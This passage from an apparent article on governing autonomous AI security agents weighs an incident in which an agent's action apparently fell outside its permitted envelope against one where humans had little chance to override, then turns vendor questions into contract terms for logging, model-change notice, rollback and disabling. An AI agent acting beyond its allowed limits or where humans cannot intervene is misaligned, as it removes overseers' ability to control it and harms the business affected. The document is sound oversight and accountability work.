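Suppose a qualified person had an 80% chance of overriding the ORD-02 action in time. In a second incident, the action was inside the envelope, but the person had only a 10% chance of overriding it, and the organisation had also failed one condition.

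| Weights | ORD-02 | Second incident |
|---|---|---|
| α = 3, β = 1, γ = 1 | 3 + 0.2 + 1 = 4.2 | 0 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 |
| α = 1, β = 3, γ = 1 | 1 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.6 | 0 + 2.7 + 1 = 3.7 |

The facts are the same in both rows, but which case is more serious changes. Better records can improve the estimate of whether someone could have intervened, but they can't settle whether breaking a limit is worse than acting when nobody can intervene. A hospital regulator might answer that question differently from a banking regulator. The weights are therefore policy choices. Kang and colleagues want to calibrate them with data from real SOCs, which could show the effects of each choice but not which one is fair.

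The score's third term is also the same whether an organisation fails one condition or all seven. If the auditor treats the missing migration window as a failure of the first condition, one mistake can add to both the first and third terms. The provider's late call doesn't reduce the shop's score either, so the formula can't divide the cost among the four parties.

Meeting all seven conditions wouldn't protect the shop from legal claims either. Kang and colleagues state that their safe harbor isn't legal immunity, which would have to come from the law. Suppose the shop had promised a business customer 99.9% availability in each 30-day month. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime, so a 78-minute outage breaks the promise however careful the shop was. Records of due care could still help the shop answer a negligence claim or a regulator's questions, but they could also reveal its failures.

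### From vendor questions to contract terms

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes two lists of questions for vendors. A vendor's answer in a sales meeting may not be binding later, so the buyer should put the important answers in the contract. The time periods below are examples.

| Subject | What the guidance suggests asking | Possible contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | How does the vendor log inputs, decisions and outputs, and reconstruct them after an incident? | The vendor keeps exact inputs, outputs and version numbers for 12 months, and supplies them within 24 hours of a request |
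| Model changes | Which outside models and services does the product depend on? | The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, prompt or tools, and keeps the old version available for another 90 days |
| Reversal | Can the customer roll back or isolate AI components without disrupting core security functions? | The vendor documents a tested reversal for every reversible action, and helps within 30 minutes if one fails |
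| Disabling | What controls can restrict or disable the AI? | The customer can disable the agent and each integration without the vendor's help, and the vendor revokes any credentials it holds within 15 minutes of a request |
| Errors | Who is accountable for an error, and how does the vendor investigate it? | The vendor joins the investigation and pays for losses from an unannounced change, up to an agreed sum |

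The guidance doesn't include a question about advance notice of model changes. Its question about dependencies comes closest, but a customer could know which model an agent uses today and still not learn of a replacement until the agent behaves differently. The notice clause needs an exception for urgent security fixes. For those, the vendor could give notice the same day, and the customer could require human approval until it has tested the new version.

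The sum in the last row matters because many software contracts limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer has paid. If the shop pays €40,000 a year and loses €300,000 in orders, such a limit would leave it with at least €260,000 of the loss, even if the vendor were entirely at fault. The shop may need insurance for the rest, or may decide not to let the agent isolate order servers.

The monitoring provider needs its own contract terms, including a deadline for calling the supervisor and a consequence for missing it. A service credit of €200 for a late call gives the provider little reason to add staff at night.

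A bank can point to DORA when it asks for some of these terms, but a small company may have to accept a vendor's standard contract. If the vendor won't promise to tell customers when the model changes, the company can send the agent a fixed set of test alerts every day. If the agent's answers change unexpectedly, the company can require human approval for the agent's actions until someone finds out why.
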